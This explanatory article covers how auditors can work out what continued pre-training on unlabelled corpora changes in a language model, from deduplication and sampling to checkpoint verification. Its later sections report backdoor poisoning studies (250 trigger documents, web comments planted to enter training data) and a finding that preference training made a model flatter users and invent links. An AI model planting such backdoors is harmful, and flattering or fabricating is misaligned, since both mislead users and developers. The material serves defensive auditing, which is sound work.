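# Auditing what continued pre-training on unlabelled data changes in a language model

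## Continued pre-training and the questions an audit asks

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers pre-train it by running an enormous body of writing through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Continued pre-training repeats this process on an already trained model with a narrower body of text, such as a hospital group's clinical notes, a law firm's case law or a publisher's newspaper archive. The weights before continued pre-training are the original model, and the weights after it are the adapted model.

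The new text is normally unlabelled, meaning that nobody has marked each document's topic, quality or source, or what the model should learn from it. Anyone who is responsible for the adapted model, or who wants to check it from outside, must therefore work out afterwards what the training data contained, what changed in the model and why.

### The training objective

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a document, the model receives the tokens so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training uses the probability the model assigned to the token that actually follows.

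Suppose a clinical note contains the words "denies chest pain", and the model assigns these three tokens probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8. Their natural logarithms are −3.00, −0.69 and −0.22. The sum, −3.91, is the log-likelihood of the phrase, and dividing it by three gives −1.30 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Values nearer zero mean that the text was more predictable to the model.

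The training loss is this same quantity with the sign reversed, taken over the entire corpus. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, write it as a plain sum; dividing by the total number of tokens T puts it in nats per token:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{n_i}\log p_\theta\left(x^{(i)}_k \mid x^{(i)}_{<k}\right)$$

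Here θ stands for the weights, N for the number of documents and n<sub>i</sub> for the length of document i. The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the model gives to token k of that document, given all the earlier tokens. Both original and continued pre-training minimise this formula. It takes no account of whether a diagnosis is correct or a letter is careful, so every document pushes the weights towards making its own wording more probable.

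Instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, uses nearly the same arithmetic as continued pre-training, but each training example pairs a request with the desired answer, and only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. Chen and colleagues produced both kinds of data from the same 20 textbooks on analog circuits. The plain text for continued pre-training came to 7.26 million tokens. The structured records for instruction tuning, each with a question, a line of thought, a worked solution and an answer, came to 112.65 million. An auditor can read in a record what the trainers wanted the model to produce, then ask the model the question and compare, but can't run this check with a page of the textbook.

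Unlabelled data comes with no statement of what training on it is meant to change, so an auditor has no ready-made list of behaviours to test. The auditor can still read the text, and every token still has a training target, which is the token after it. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference between labelled and unlabelled data as a change of unit, from a labelled task to a stream of text. The data's owner may still have labels for topic, quality or origin, but the training objective doesn't use them.

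### Starting from a finished model

Continued pre-training has the same objective as training from random weights, but it needs different treatment because it starts from a finished model, whose existing abilities it can weaken. Researchers call this forgetting, which means that the adapted model predicts the old kinds of text less well than the original did, or performs worse on tasks the original could do.

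Much depends on the learning rate. Each training step moves the weights a small distance in a direction that should lower the loss on the current batch of text, and the learning rate scales that distance. Developers usually finish pre-training with the rate turned down low. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, worked with models of 405 million and about 10 billion parameters (a parameter is one weight). In experiments on the smaller size they found that simply carrying on at the low rate left the model poorly adapted to new text. Raising the rate again and then lowering it a second time worked better. Their schedule first climbs in a straight line over a warm-up period,

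$$\eta_t = \eta_{\max}\,\frac{t}{T_{\text{warmup}}}$$

and then falls along half a cosine wave:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \frac{\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}}{2}\left(1+\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{t-T_{\text{warmup}}}{t_{\text{end}}-T_{\text{warmup}}}\right)\right)$$

In the main runs, the learning rate peaked at 0.0003 and ended at 0.00003, so it was 0.000165 halfway through the decay. A higher peak led to more adaptation and more forgetting.

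The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, mixing some of the original pre-training text into the new corpus. Ibrahim and colleagues held the computing budget fixed, so replayed tokens displaced new ones. With a budget of 100 billion tokens, for example, 5% replay means training on 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones. They settled on 5% when moving a model between two English collections and 25% when moving it from English to German. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments moving small models from English to Spanish, a low learning rate reduced forgetting, and replay made a high rate usable.

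More recent methods do not fix the replay share in advance. For each batch, *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks old and new candidate texts together and, by default, selects the top-scoring half. A replay text scores highly if the model's loss on it has risen since training began, and a new text scores highly if the model still predicts it much worse than a specialist model does. In one German run, the replay share came out at 24%. Because the texts are selected during training, an auditor cannot determine what the model trained on from the training recipe and the candidate texts alone, and needs a log of the selections.

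The source of the replayed text also matters, because many organisations adapt models they did not build and have no access to the original pre-training data. Thede and colleagues had this problem with the Qwen models and substituted data from another model family. An adapted model may therefore have been trained on general text that neither its original developer nor the owner of the specialist corpus selected.

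### A Swedish newspaper model

*Reading the News* (Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2026) describes such a run in unusual detail. The corpus started as 21.7 million articles that the publisher Bonnier News put out between 1991 and 2026. Cleaning, filtering and removing near-duplicates left 14.6 million articles, or 8.5 billion tokens. The filters removed sports results and weather reports that software had written from templates, along with republished press releases, birthday greetings and obituaries. These decisions shaped what the model would learn, and an auditor who saw only the final corpus would have to infer them.

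The original models were the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter base versions of Ministral 3, from the French company Mistral. Since Mistral has not disclosed its pre-training data, the researchers drew their replay text from Common Corpus, an openly licensed collection. They tried every combination of three additions to the news text (code, English and general Swedish), each making up 10% of any mixture that included it. The eight resulting mixtures ranged from 100% to 70% news. The learning rate rose to 0.00005 over the first tenth of training, then fell to 0.000005 on a cosine schedule. Each step covered 64 sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, or roughly a million tokens in total, and 8,000 steps made about one pass over the news corpus. The 8-billion-parameter model trained for the equivalent of four passes.

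Borggren and colleagues, who ran the training, note that even they cannot tell how far their articles overlap with the data Ministral had already been trained on. If the adapted model reproduces facts from a 2015 news story, those facts may have come from Bonnier's archive or from Mistral's earlier training data. Outsiders can check much less, because the publisher has not released the corpus, the code or the adapted models.

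### Contents, change and cause

In an invented example, a hospital group further trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million clinical documents of about 1,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in all. That is slightly more than the Swedish corpus and much more than the hospital corpus in *Building Patient Journeys in Hebrew* (2025), which held about five million records and 0.7 billion tokens. A person reading one document a minute for eight hours a day would need 57 years to finish. With the Swedish batch size, the run would take about 9,500 steps, each averaging over roughly a thousand documents.

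Some time later, doctors notice that the adapted model recommends a certain antibiotic once a day, but the hospital's protocol calls for two doses. An audit could try to answer any of three questions, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

One audit question is what the data contained. A search finds 3,000 discharge letters that prescribe the drug once a day. This does not establish that the model changed. The original model may already have favoured the single dose, or the letters may have had little effect because 40,000 others gave the correct instruction.

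Another question is how the adapted model differs from the original. The auditor gives both models the same half-finished sentence and reads off the probability each assigns to "once". The original model gives 0.10 and the adapted model 0.60. The comparison shows a real and large change but not what caused it, so the 3,000 letters are only a suspected cause.

The last question is which data caused the change. The most direct test is a control run, which repeats the training exactly but leaves out the suspect letters. Suppose the model from that run gives "once" a probability of 0.55. Removing the letters has undone only 0.05 of a rise of 0.50, so most of the effect must come from something else. Perhaps the corpus mentions hundreds of other medicines that patients do take once a day, and the model learned the general pattern. A search for the antibiotic's name would not have found those documents.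 The control run doesn't show what else the corpus contains or how else the model has changed, because it was designed around a single sentence about a single drug.

An auditor therefore has to decide which question to answer before collecting evidence. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) treats this as the starting point for auditing in general, where evidence supports or fails to support a specified claim within a specified scope. For example, "the corpus contained no records from the psychiatric ward" and "the model does not reveal psychiatric records" are different claims, and either could be true while the other is false.

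### What the auditor can reach

Which of these questions an auditor can answer depends largely on access, but papers define the levels of access differently. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define black-box access as sending inputs and reading outputs. Gray-box access adds partial views such as token probabilities, and white-box access adds the weights and all internal activity. They place training data, documentation and source code in a separate "outside-the-box" category. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, include training data in white-box access. Because the two schemes differ on training data, the item that matters most for continued pre-training, it is safer to name the materials available to the auditor than to rely on these labels.

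| What the auditor holds | What it makes possible | Question it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Asking questions; comparing answers if the original model is also available; catching training text that the model repeats | Change, in part; contents, occasionally |
| Token probabilities | Computing the log-likelihood of any chosen text under the model | Change, more finely; contents, through tests of whether a document was in the data |
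| Both sets of weights | Running both models without limit; comparing weights and internal activity directly | Change |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Dating a change to a stretch of the training run | Change; cause, if the order of the data is known |
| Corpus | Searching, counting and sampling documents | Contents; cause, in combination with the weights |
| Training code and settings, with the corpus and original weights | Control runs | Cause |

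The first three rows build on one another, since anyone who holds the weights can compute probabilities and generate outputs. Access to the corpus is separate. A researcher with both sets of weights may never have seen any of the training text, while a hospital's records office may know the text thoroughly but be unable to run the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that access in real investigations is often fragmented in this way.

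Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should get at least black-box access, partly because whatever a query reveals is certainly true of the system under audit. This is a good argument when the question is what changed, but even then, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out, sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs. Outputs alone reveal very little about contents or cause. Yet outside evaluators of the leading companies' models seldom get more than outputs. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that these evaluators rarely if ever receive training data.

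Even with full access, an auditor who follows the training recipe exactly will end up with slightly different weights, as *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A control run therefore differs from the audited run because of both the missing data and this numerical noise, and an auditor may need several runs to tell the two effects apart. In the antibiotic example, a drop from 0.60 to 0.55 would not show that the missing data mattered if repeats with the full corpus ranged from 0.52 to 0.66.

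### Reading the score of a test

Many audit methods give each document a score, and someone has to decide how high a score must be to count as a finding. Cen and Alur treat this as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for instance that a given letter was not in the training data, and rejects it only if the score passes a threshold. The threshold determines how often the test raises a false alarm.

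Suppose an auditor tests ten letters, five from the clinical corpus and five from outside it. The corpus letters score 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2, and the others score 8, 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the auditor flags every letter that scores above 5 as part of the corpus, they flag three of the five corpus letters, a true-positive rate of 60%, and one of the five outside letters, a false-positive rate of 20%. Moving the threshold can change either rate, and plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

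The area under that curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen letter from the corpus scores higher than a randomly chosen letter from outside it. Here the corpus letter scores higher in 18 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.72. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

An AUC can make a test look better than it is, because it averages over thresholds that no auditor would use. An accusation that a hospital trained on a particular patient's file should rest on a test with a very low false-positive rate. To avoid any false alarms among these ten letters, the auditor must raise the threshold to 8, and the test then catches one corpus letter in five. This is the reason for quoting the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%.

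Both rates leave out how common the thing is that the auditor is looking for. Prevalence is the share of true cases among all the items screened, and precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases. With π for prevalence, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

An auditor might run a test on 100,000 documents that catches 20% of those in the training corpus, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If half the documents were in the corpus, the test correctly flags 10,000 and wrongly flags 500, a precision of 95%. If only 1,000 were in the corpus, it correctly flags 200 and wrongly flags 990. Precision falls to 17%, which means about five in six flagged documents were never in the training data.

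## Finding out what an unlabelled corpus contains

Suppose the hospital group gives its auditor all 10 million documents. That is too many to read, so the auditor has to count, search and sort the text with software and read only samples. The methods differ mainly in how much the auditor must know in advance. To search for a phrase, the auditor must know the wording, and to use a classifier, the category. Clustering requires neither but shows only what is common.

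### Copies and near-copies

A hash function turns a document into a short number. Identical documents get the same number, so a program can find every exact copy in one pass. But changing a single character changes the number, so this method misses near-copies. Clinical records contain many of these, such as template letters with a new name at the top.

Programs find near-copies by comparing texts' sets of short overlapping word sequences, called shingles. For example, "patient denies chest pain at rest" and "patient denies chest pain on exertion" each contain four three-word shingles. They share two and have six distinct shingles between them, so their Jaccard similarity (shared shingles divided by all distinct ones) is 2/6, or about 0.33.

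Comparing every pair among 10 million documents would take 50 trillion comparisons. The usual shortcut, MinHash, runs all of a document's shingles through a hash function and keeps only the smallest result. The chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity. Many hash functions together give each document a signature, which the program cuts into bands. It then compares only documents that agree on an entire band. With b bands of r values each, two documents of similarity S become a candidate pair with probability

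$$P = 1-(1-S^{r})^{b}$$

*MegaMath* (2025), which describes a collection of mathematical text, gives the same formula with the two letters swapped. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) used eight bands of eight values on about 300,000 Polish documents from 1800 to 1918. With these settings, the formula gives a 0.99 chance of finding a pair with a similarity of 0.9. At 0.8, the threshold for counting as a duplicate, the chance is 0.77, so the search misses almost a quarter of the pairs there. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses 14 bands of eight, which raises the chance at 0.8 to 0.92 but requires more comparisons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds a final check that counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other, and still accepts some false positives for speed.

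Jaccard similarity is poor at detecting a short text inside a long one. If a doctor pastes a letter of 500 shingles into a record that then has 5,000, the similarity is only 0.1, and MinHash will almost never pair the two. The better measure is containment, the share of the short text's shingles that appear in the long one, which here is 100%. After removing near-duplicates, Kocur tested 2,944 sampled documents for containment and found that about 6% were at least half contained in the training text.

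An auditor should run these checks on the exact corpus used in training, including duplicates, because removing them hides how often each text occurred.

### Searching for a phrase

To find the letters about the antibiotic, the auditor can build an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. A program finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the list, and their positions give the count. Each search takes about 34 steps for a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

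*Infini-gram* (2024) describes indexes of this kind covering 5 trillion tokens. On one large collection, a count took under 20 milliseconds on average. The index takes seven bytes per token, or 70 GB for the hospital corpus. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shrank the index to 44% of the size of the text by storing only every 32nd entry of the array and recomputing the rest when needed. One machine indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days.

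A count of zero from such an index is reliable, but only for the exact string searched. Doctors may write "once daily", "OD" or "every 24 hours", and a search for "once a day" finds none of them. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) also accepts words with similar meanings and allows for a missing or extra word. On 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of its searches finished within 0.28 seconds. In a test for benchmark questions that had leaked into training text, exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions. The softer search flagged 36 more, and 29 of those proved correct on inspection. The softer search still cannot match "U.S." with "United States", because it compares text word by word.

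A test question is harder to find in training data when it has been completely reworded. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for training text that poses the same problem as a test question in different words. They converted 260 GB of the training data for Olmo 3, an open model, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together. A language model then judged the closest matches. They found at least one equivalent in the training data for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming.

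Standard filters would have removed few of these matches. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and all the filters together caught 10.9%. Together they caught 0.6% on MBPP, a second programming benchmark. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers had already removed documents with runs of matching word sequences from part of the data. That probably removed the easiest cases, so these figures may somewhat understate what the filters can catch.

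The embedding step took two days on eight H100 chips, so the hospital corpus, at roughly 40 GB, would take about seven hours. On 190 pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues labelled by hand, the judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates, but it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem formed part of the other. The search needs a starting text, in this case the benchmark question.

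### Sorting by topic and quality

An auditor often knows what kind of document to look for but has no example of it. Kocur wanted a corpus with nothing written after 1918 and could not trust the catalogue dates, so the audit searched for website boilerplate, later years and words such as "gestapo". Many of these clues were false. "Stalin" was a surname in the 1914 press, scanning errors had turned 1289 into 1989, and a loan from 1908 ran until 1968. The archive's own records showed that 13 scans came from a lending collection of modern editions. The date field had flagged none of them. After training, another check of library records found 90 texts from after 1918, including 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the 1930s. The filter had relied on the library's period labels, which described the original works, not the translations.

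A classifier learns the category from labelled examples instead of relying on a word list. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses both to remove text related to biological threats. Only documents with more than two terms from a blocklist go on to the classifier, which experts helped to train. This step screened out 92% of the pre-training documents, so the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. However, the method misses relevant documents that avoid the listed terms.

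Label accuracy depends on the category. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compares topic labels from the language model GPT-4.1 with human ones. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases caught and runs from 0 to 1. Religion scored 0.93, and lifestyle and personal advice scored 0.46. Quality is also a vague category, and the classifier in *Gaperon* (2025), which sorts web pages into low, medium and high quality, scored 0.75 against labels from a larger model. Human labels are an uncertain reference too. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), six annotators labelled 1,150 documents, and each agreed more with the language models than with the other annotators.

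A classifier that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate of how common a kind of document is. If it flags 8% of the corpus, and a hand-checked sample shows that it catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, the true share is about (0.08 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or 5.7%. This correction is useless for rare documents, because nearly everything the classifier flags is a false alarm. Suppose 250 documents in a corpus of 10 million are bad, and a classifier catches 99% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags about 248 bad documents and 100,000 good ones. A person reading one a minute would need over 200 working days to check them all.

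Labels for entire documents can also miss short passages that differ in topic from the rest of the document. For example, a long discharge letter with one sentence of dangerous advice would still reasonably be labelled a discharge letter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models can learn from such passages.

When the auditor has no category in mind, software can group the documents' embeddings into clusters, and a person or a language model can name each cluster after reading a few of its documents. This gives a quick overview of the corpus and may reveal, for example, a large block of insurance correspondence that nobody mentioned. But someone has to check that the clusters make sense. *ProxAnn* (2025) tests this by asking at least four people per topic to work out its category from examples, since people give different answers when a topic is incoherent.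 Small groups of documents are also easy to miss. With 1,000 clusters, the average one holds 10,000 hospital documents, so 250 bad documents would make up only 2.5% of a cluster that size even if they all landed in it.

### How many documents to read

Reading a random sample needs no search term or category, and the auditor can calculate its limits. If k of the N documents are bad, one random draw misses them with probability 1 − k/N, and n draws all miss with that probability multiplied by itself n times. The chance of including at least one bad document is therefore

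$$P \approx 1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^{n}$$

The formula is approximate because an auditor would not draw the same document twice, but the error is small when the sample is a small part of the corpus. With 250 bad documents among 10 million, a sample of 1,000 has a 2.5% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 10,000 has a 22% chance. A 95% chance requires a sample of about three times N/k, which is 120,000 documents here.

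| Documents in the corpus | Bad documents | Sample for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 250 | 12,000 |
| 10 million | 250 | 120,000 |
| 100 million | 250 | 1.2 million |
| 10 million | 3,000 | 10,000 |

If the number of bad documents stays the same, the sample has to grow in proportion to the corpus to be as likely to include one. The last row corresponds to the 3,000 discharge letters in the antibiotic example. A sample is much more likely to include some of these, but a reader who doesn't know the hospital's protocol would overlook them.

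By the same rule, if 10,000 random documents contain nothing bad, the auditor can be 95% confident that the bad share is below 3 in 10,000. This corpus could still contain up to 3,000 bad documents.

A person would need 250 working days to read 120,000 documents, so a language model would have to do most of the reading. It will miss some bad documents and flag some harmless ones. If it recognises only 70% of bad documents, the sample must grow to about 171,000 to compensate. The original 120,000 contain three bad documents on average, and a model with a 1% false-positive rate would also flag about 1,200 harmless ones.

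It is sometimes feasible to have a model read the entire corpus. With a model the size of the adapted one, this takes about a third of the computation of one training pass. Reading everything removes the risk of missing the documents by chance, but raises the number of false alarms to 100,000.

The auditor can sample fewer documents with a good guess about where the bad ones are. If all 250 came from one clinic with 200,000 documents, a random sample of 2,400 from that clinic would have the same 95% chance of including at least one bad document.

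### Why 250 documents can matter

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether 250 documents among 10 million can affect a model by planting documents that teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens.

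They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training sets in the main runs ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, so the smallest training set had 6 billion tokens. They ran each setting three times, training 72 models in total. To measure success, they compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it rises as text becomes less predictable. Text was already noticeably broken at an increase of 50.

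The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The outcome depended on the number of planted documents and very little on their share of the corpus.

A second experiment is closer to continued pre-training. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through its original run, adding documents that trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of planted documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. When training continued on clean text alone, the effect slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the planted documents.

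These results do not make 250 planted documents a general danger threshold. The experiments tested only simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and they did not test whether a behaviour planted in pre-training survives realistic post-training. The model also had no clean examples of what else might follow the trigger. The antibiotic letters are different, because 40,000 other letters give the correct dose. The worrying case for an auditor is therefore a deliberately planted behaviour with a rare trigger, which ordinary behavioural tests are also unlikely to include.

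### How planted text gets in

Many developers mix in general web text as replay, and outsiders can add to that text more easily than they can add letters to a hospital archive. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in training data. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13% of pages.

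At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 planted pages in the corpus has to comment on roughly 190,000 pages, which software can automate. The estimate depends on one filtering pipeline, and Graf and colleagues posted no comments on live websites. The target of 250 comes from other experiments, which inserted much longer text. The simulated comments from Graf and colleagues averaged under 40 words, so 250 of them might well have less effect.

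A separate experiment measured the effect of planted text by training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one brand over another. When planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning on clean data cut this 19-point gap to under 3 points. Adapted models without such tuning would keep more of the effect.

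### When harmless-looking text has effects

An auditor who looks only for documents that a careful reader would recognise as bad may miss others that affect the model. In experiments on subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from text written by another model with that preference, even though the text is about something else.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built several such datasets, using people and language models to remove anything that mentioned or hinted at the target. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on each and asked it for its favourite animal, leader or place. After training on the Reagan data, it named Ronald Reagan in 98.4% of answers, up from 9.4%. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found any risk in the datasets. This is unsurprising because the datasets had already been through similar screening, but it confirms that text can pass inspection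 and still change a model considerably.

Wang and colleagues also tried to predict the changes without training. Their method runs the original model on the dataset and records its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token of each example. It averages these over the n examples and adds the result, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activations while it answers the test question:

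$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{(l)}$$

Here a is the activation at layer l on the test question, and h<sub>i</sub> is the activation at the same layer for training example i. If the data have a common leaning, averaging should preserve it and cancel out the differences between examples. The method took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for actual training.

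| Target | Original model | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The panda and UK predictions are close. The Reagan prediction is in the right direction but misses most of the change, and the New York prediction is in the wrong direction. Training on ordinary control data also cut the New York figure, to 0.8%, so the drop probably came from fine-tuning in general rather than from anything hidden in the text.

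The good predictions deserve caution too, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of values for α and reported the best result. An auditor who doesn't know the outcome can't choose α that way. Wang and colleagues also tested only datasets in which every example had the hidden leaning. In a hospital corpus of 10 million documents, a few hundred unusual ones would barely change the average.

### Why preference data are easier to predict from

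Prediction has worked better for preference training, a part of post-training in which each example contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 such examples. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as refusing a request or writing in bullet points.

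For each pair, they compared how often a feature appeared in the preferred and the rejected response. They then grouped the pairs by topic and calculated

$$\Delta = \text{average difference inside the group} - \text{average difference outside it}$$

Suppose refusal features appear in 20% of preferred responses and 60% of rejected ones when the request is for crime fiction, and that the two rates are equal for other requests. Δ is then −0.4, so training should make the model refuse requests for crime fiction less often.

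Bhalla and colleagues trained the model and compared its responses before and after. Their predictions across the whole dataset accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed (R² of 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt had an R² of only 0.58. Many of those kinds made up about 0.1% of the data, often too little to change the model noticeably.

The method also revealed behaviours that few people would think to test for. In *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire, the company behind the research, reports that training on Dolci made a model flatter users who sent it nonsensical physics theories and add invented web links to answers on sensitive topics. Overall tests of flattery had shown almost no change. Ai2 (2026), the institute that publishes Dolci, quotes one of the researchers as saying that access to the individual preferred and rejected responses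 made the predictions and the tracing possible.

The two responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so most of what they share cancels out, and the remaining differences show how training will change the model. An unlabelled document such as a discharge letter has no rejected counterpart, so training makes all its features more probable, including the drug, the dose, the abbreviations, the formal tone and any spelling mistakes. Counting these features shows which are common in the corpus, but the original model may already predict many of them well, and training on text it predicts well changes it very little.

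An auditor could construct a contrast by having the original model complete the first half of each letter and treating its ending as the rejected response. Features more common in the real endings than in the model's would then be candidates for what training will strengthen. Neither group tested this on plain text, and Goodfire says the stages it still plans to cover include mid-training, a late stage of pre-training that resembles continued pre-training.

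## Checking a corpus against the weights

Searching and sampling a corpus shows an auditor what it contains, but not whether the developer trained on it, or only on it. A hospital group could hand over 10 million clinical documents and omit, by mistake or on purpose, a batch of psychiatric records that it also used in training. If the developer declares a corpus, the auditor can check whether it produced the weights. If the developer declares no corpus, but the original and adapted models are both available, the auditor can try to infer what kind of text would turn the first into the second.

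### Committing to the data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defined the task of checking a declared corpus and named it proof-of-training-data. The developer gives the auditor a transcript of the run containing the dataset, the training code and settings, and checkpoints saved along the way. The auditor could repeat the entire run, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined.

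Without further rules, a transcript is easy to fake. A developer could present the finished weights as the starting point and claim that training barely moved them. It could also construct artificial documents whose gradients (the directions in which they push the weights) steer a false run towards the right end point. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues make the data determine the random choices in training. The developer computes a hash of every document, joins the hashes together and hashes the result:

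$$h_i = H(d_i),\qquad s = H\left(h_1 \,\Vert\, h_2 \,\Vert\, \dots \,\Vert\, h_N \,\Vert\, r\right)$$

H is a cryptographic hash function, d<sub>i</sub> is document i of N, ∥ joins two strings, and r is a 32-bit number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. The seed s fixes the random starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in any document produces a new seed and an unrelated order, so a developer cannot choose an order and then design documents to suit it. The developer leaves the documents at the end of the order out of training and uses them as a comparison set.

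Continued pre-training starts from a finished model, so the seed cannot generate its starting weights. Choi and colleagues allow for training on a series of datasets with a new seed for each, and a continued run fits that pattern. The auditor has to confirm the starting weights another way, for example by comparing them with a published release. The trainer must also fix the data order before training begins, which rules out Replay on Demand because it picks each batch according to the model's current losses.

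### Testing the checkpoints

Suppose the hospital's run of 9,500 steps saves a checkpoint every 500 steps. The checkpoints divide the run into 19 segments of about 526,000 documents each. For each segment, the auditor tests whether its documents explain the change between the checkpoints on either side.

The test depends on a short-lived form of overfitting. Just after training on a document, a model predicts it slightly better than comparable text it has not trained on, and this advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure the advantage as the average loss on held-out documents minus the loss on document d, and look at how much it jumps over a segment:

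$$\mathcal{M}(d,W)=\overline{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{held-out}}(W)-\mathcal{L}(d,W),\qquad \Delta_{\mathcal{M}}(d,i)=\mathcal{M}(d,W_i)-\mathcal{M}(d,W_{i-1})$$

For example, the loss on a letter might fall from 2.10 to 1.95 during a segment while the average held-out loss falls from 2.08 to 2.05. The advantage, which is the average held-out loss minus the letter's loss, rises from −0.02 to 0.10, an increase of 0.12.

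One jump is weak evidence, so the auditor samples many documents. If the declared order is false, each sampled document's jump is equally likely to be above or below the median jump for all training documents. The chance that at least 65 out of 100 would then be above the median is about 0.2%.

Comparing jumps can also put an upper bound on the share of a segment that the developer skipped. By definition, a tenth of held-out documents fall in the bottom tenth of held-out jumps. Suppose that only 2% of documents fall that low when the developer trains on all of them. If the developer skips half the segment, the share that falls that low is half of 2% plus half of 10%, or 6%. Dividing 6% by 10% gives an upper bound of 0.6, which is above the true skipped share of 0.5.

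Finally, the auditor re-runs some segments. These include any with a sudden change in held-out loss or an unusually large movement of the weights, plus a few random ones. Starting from the checkpoint before the segment, the auditor trains on the declared documents and compares the result Ŵ<sub>i</sub> with the declared checkpoint W<sub>i</sub>. The segment passes if the gap is small relative to how far the weights moved:

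$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i-W_i\rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert+\lVert W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert\right)}<\varepsilon$$

With a 1% sample of documents, the loss-based tests use 1.3% as much computation as the original run. Re-running two of the hospital's 19 segments would add another 10.5%.

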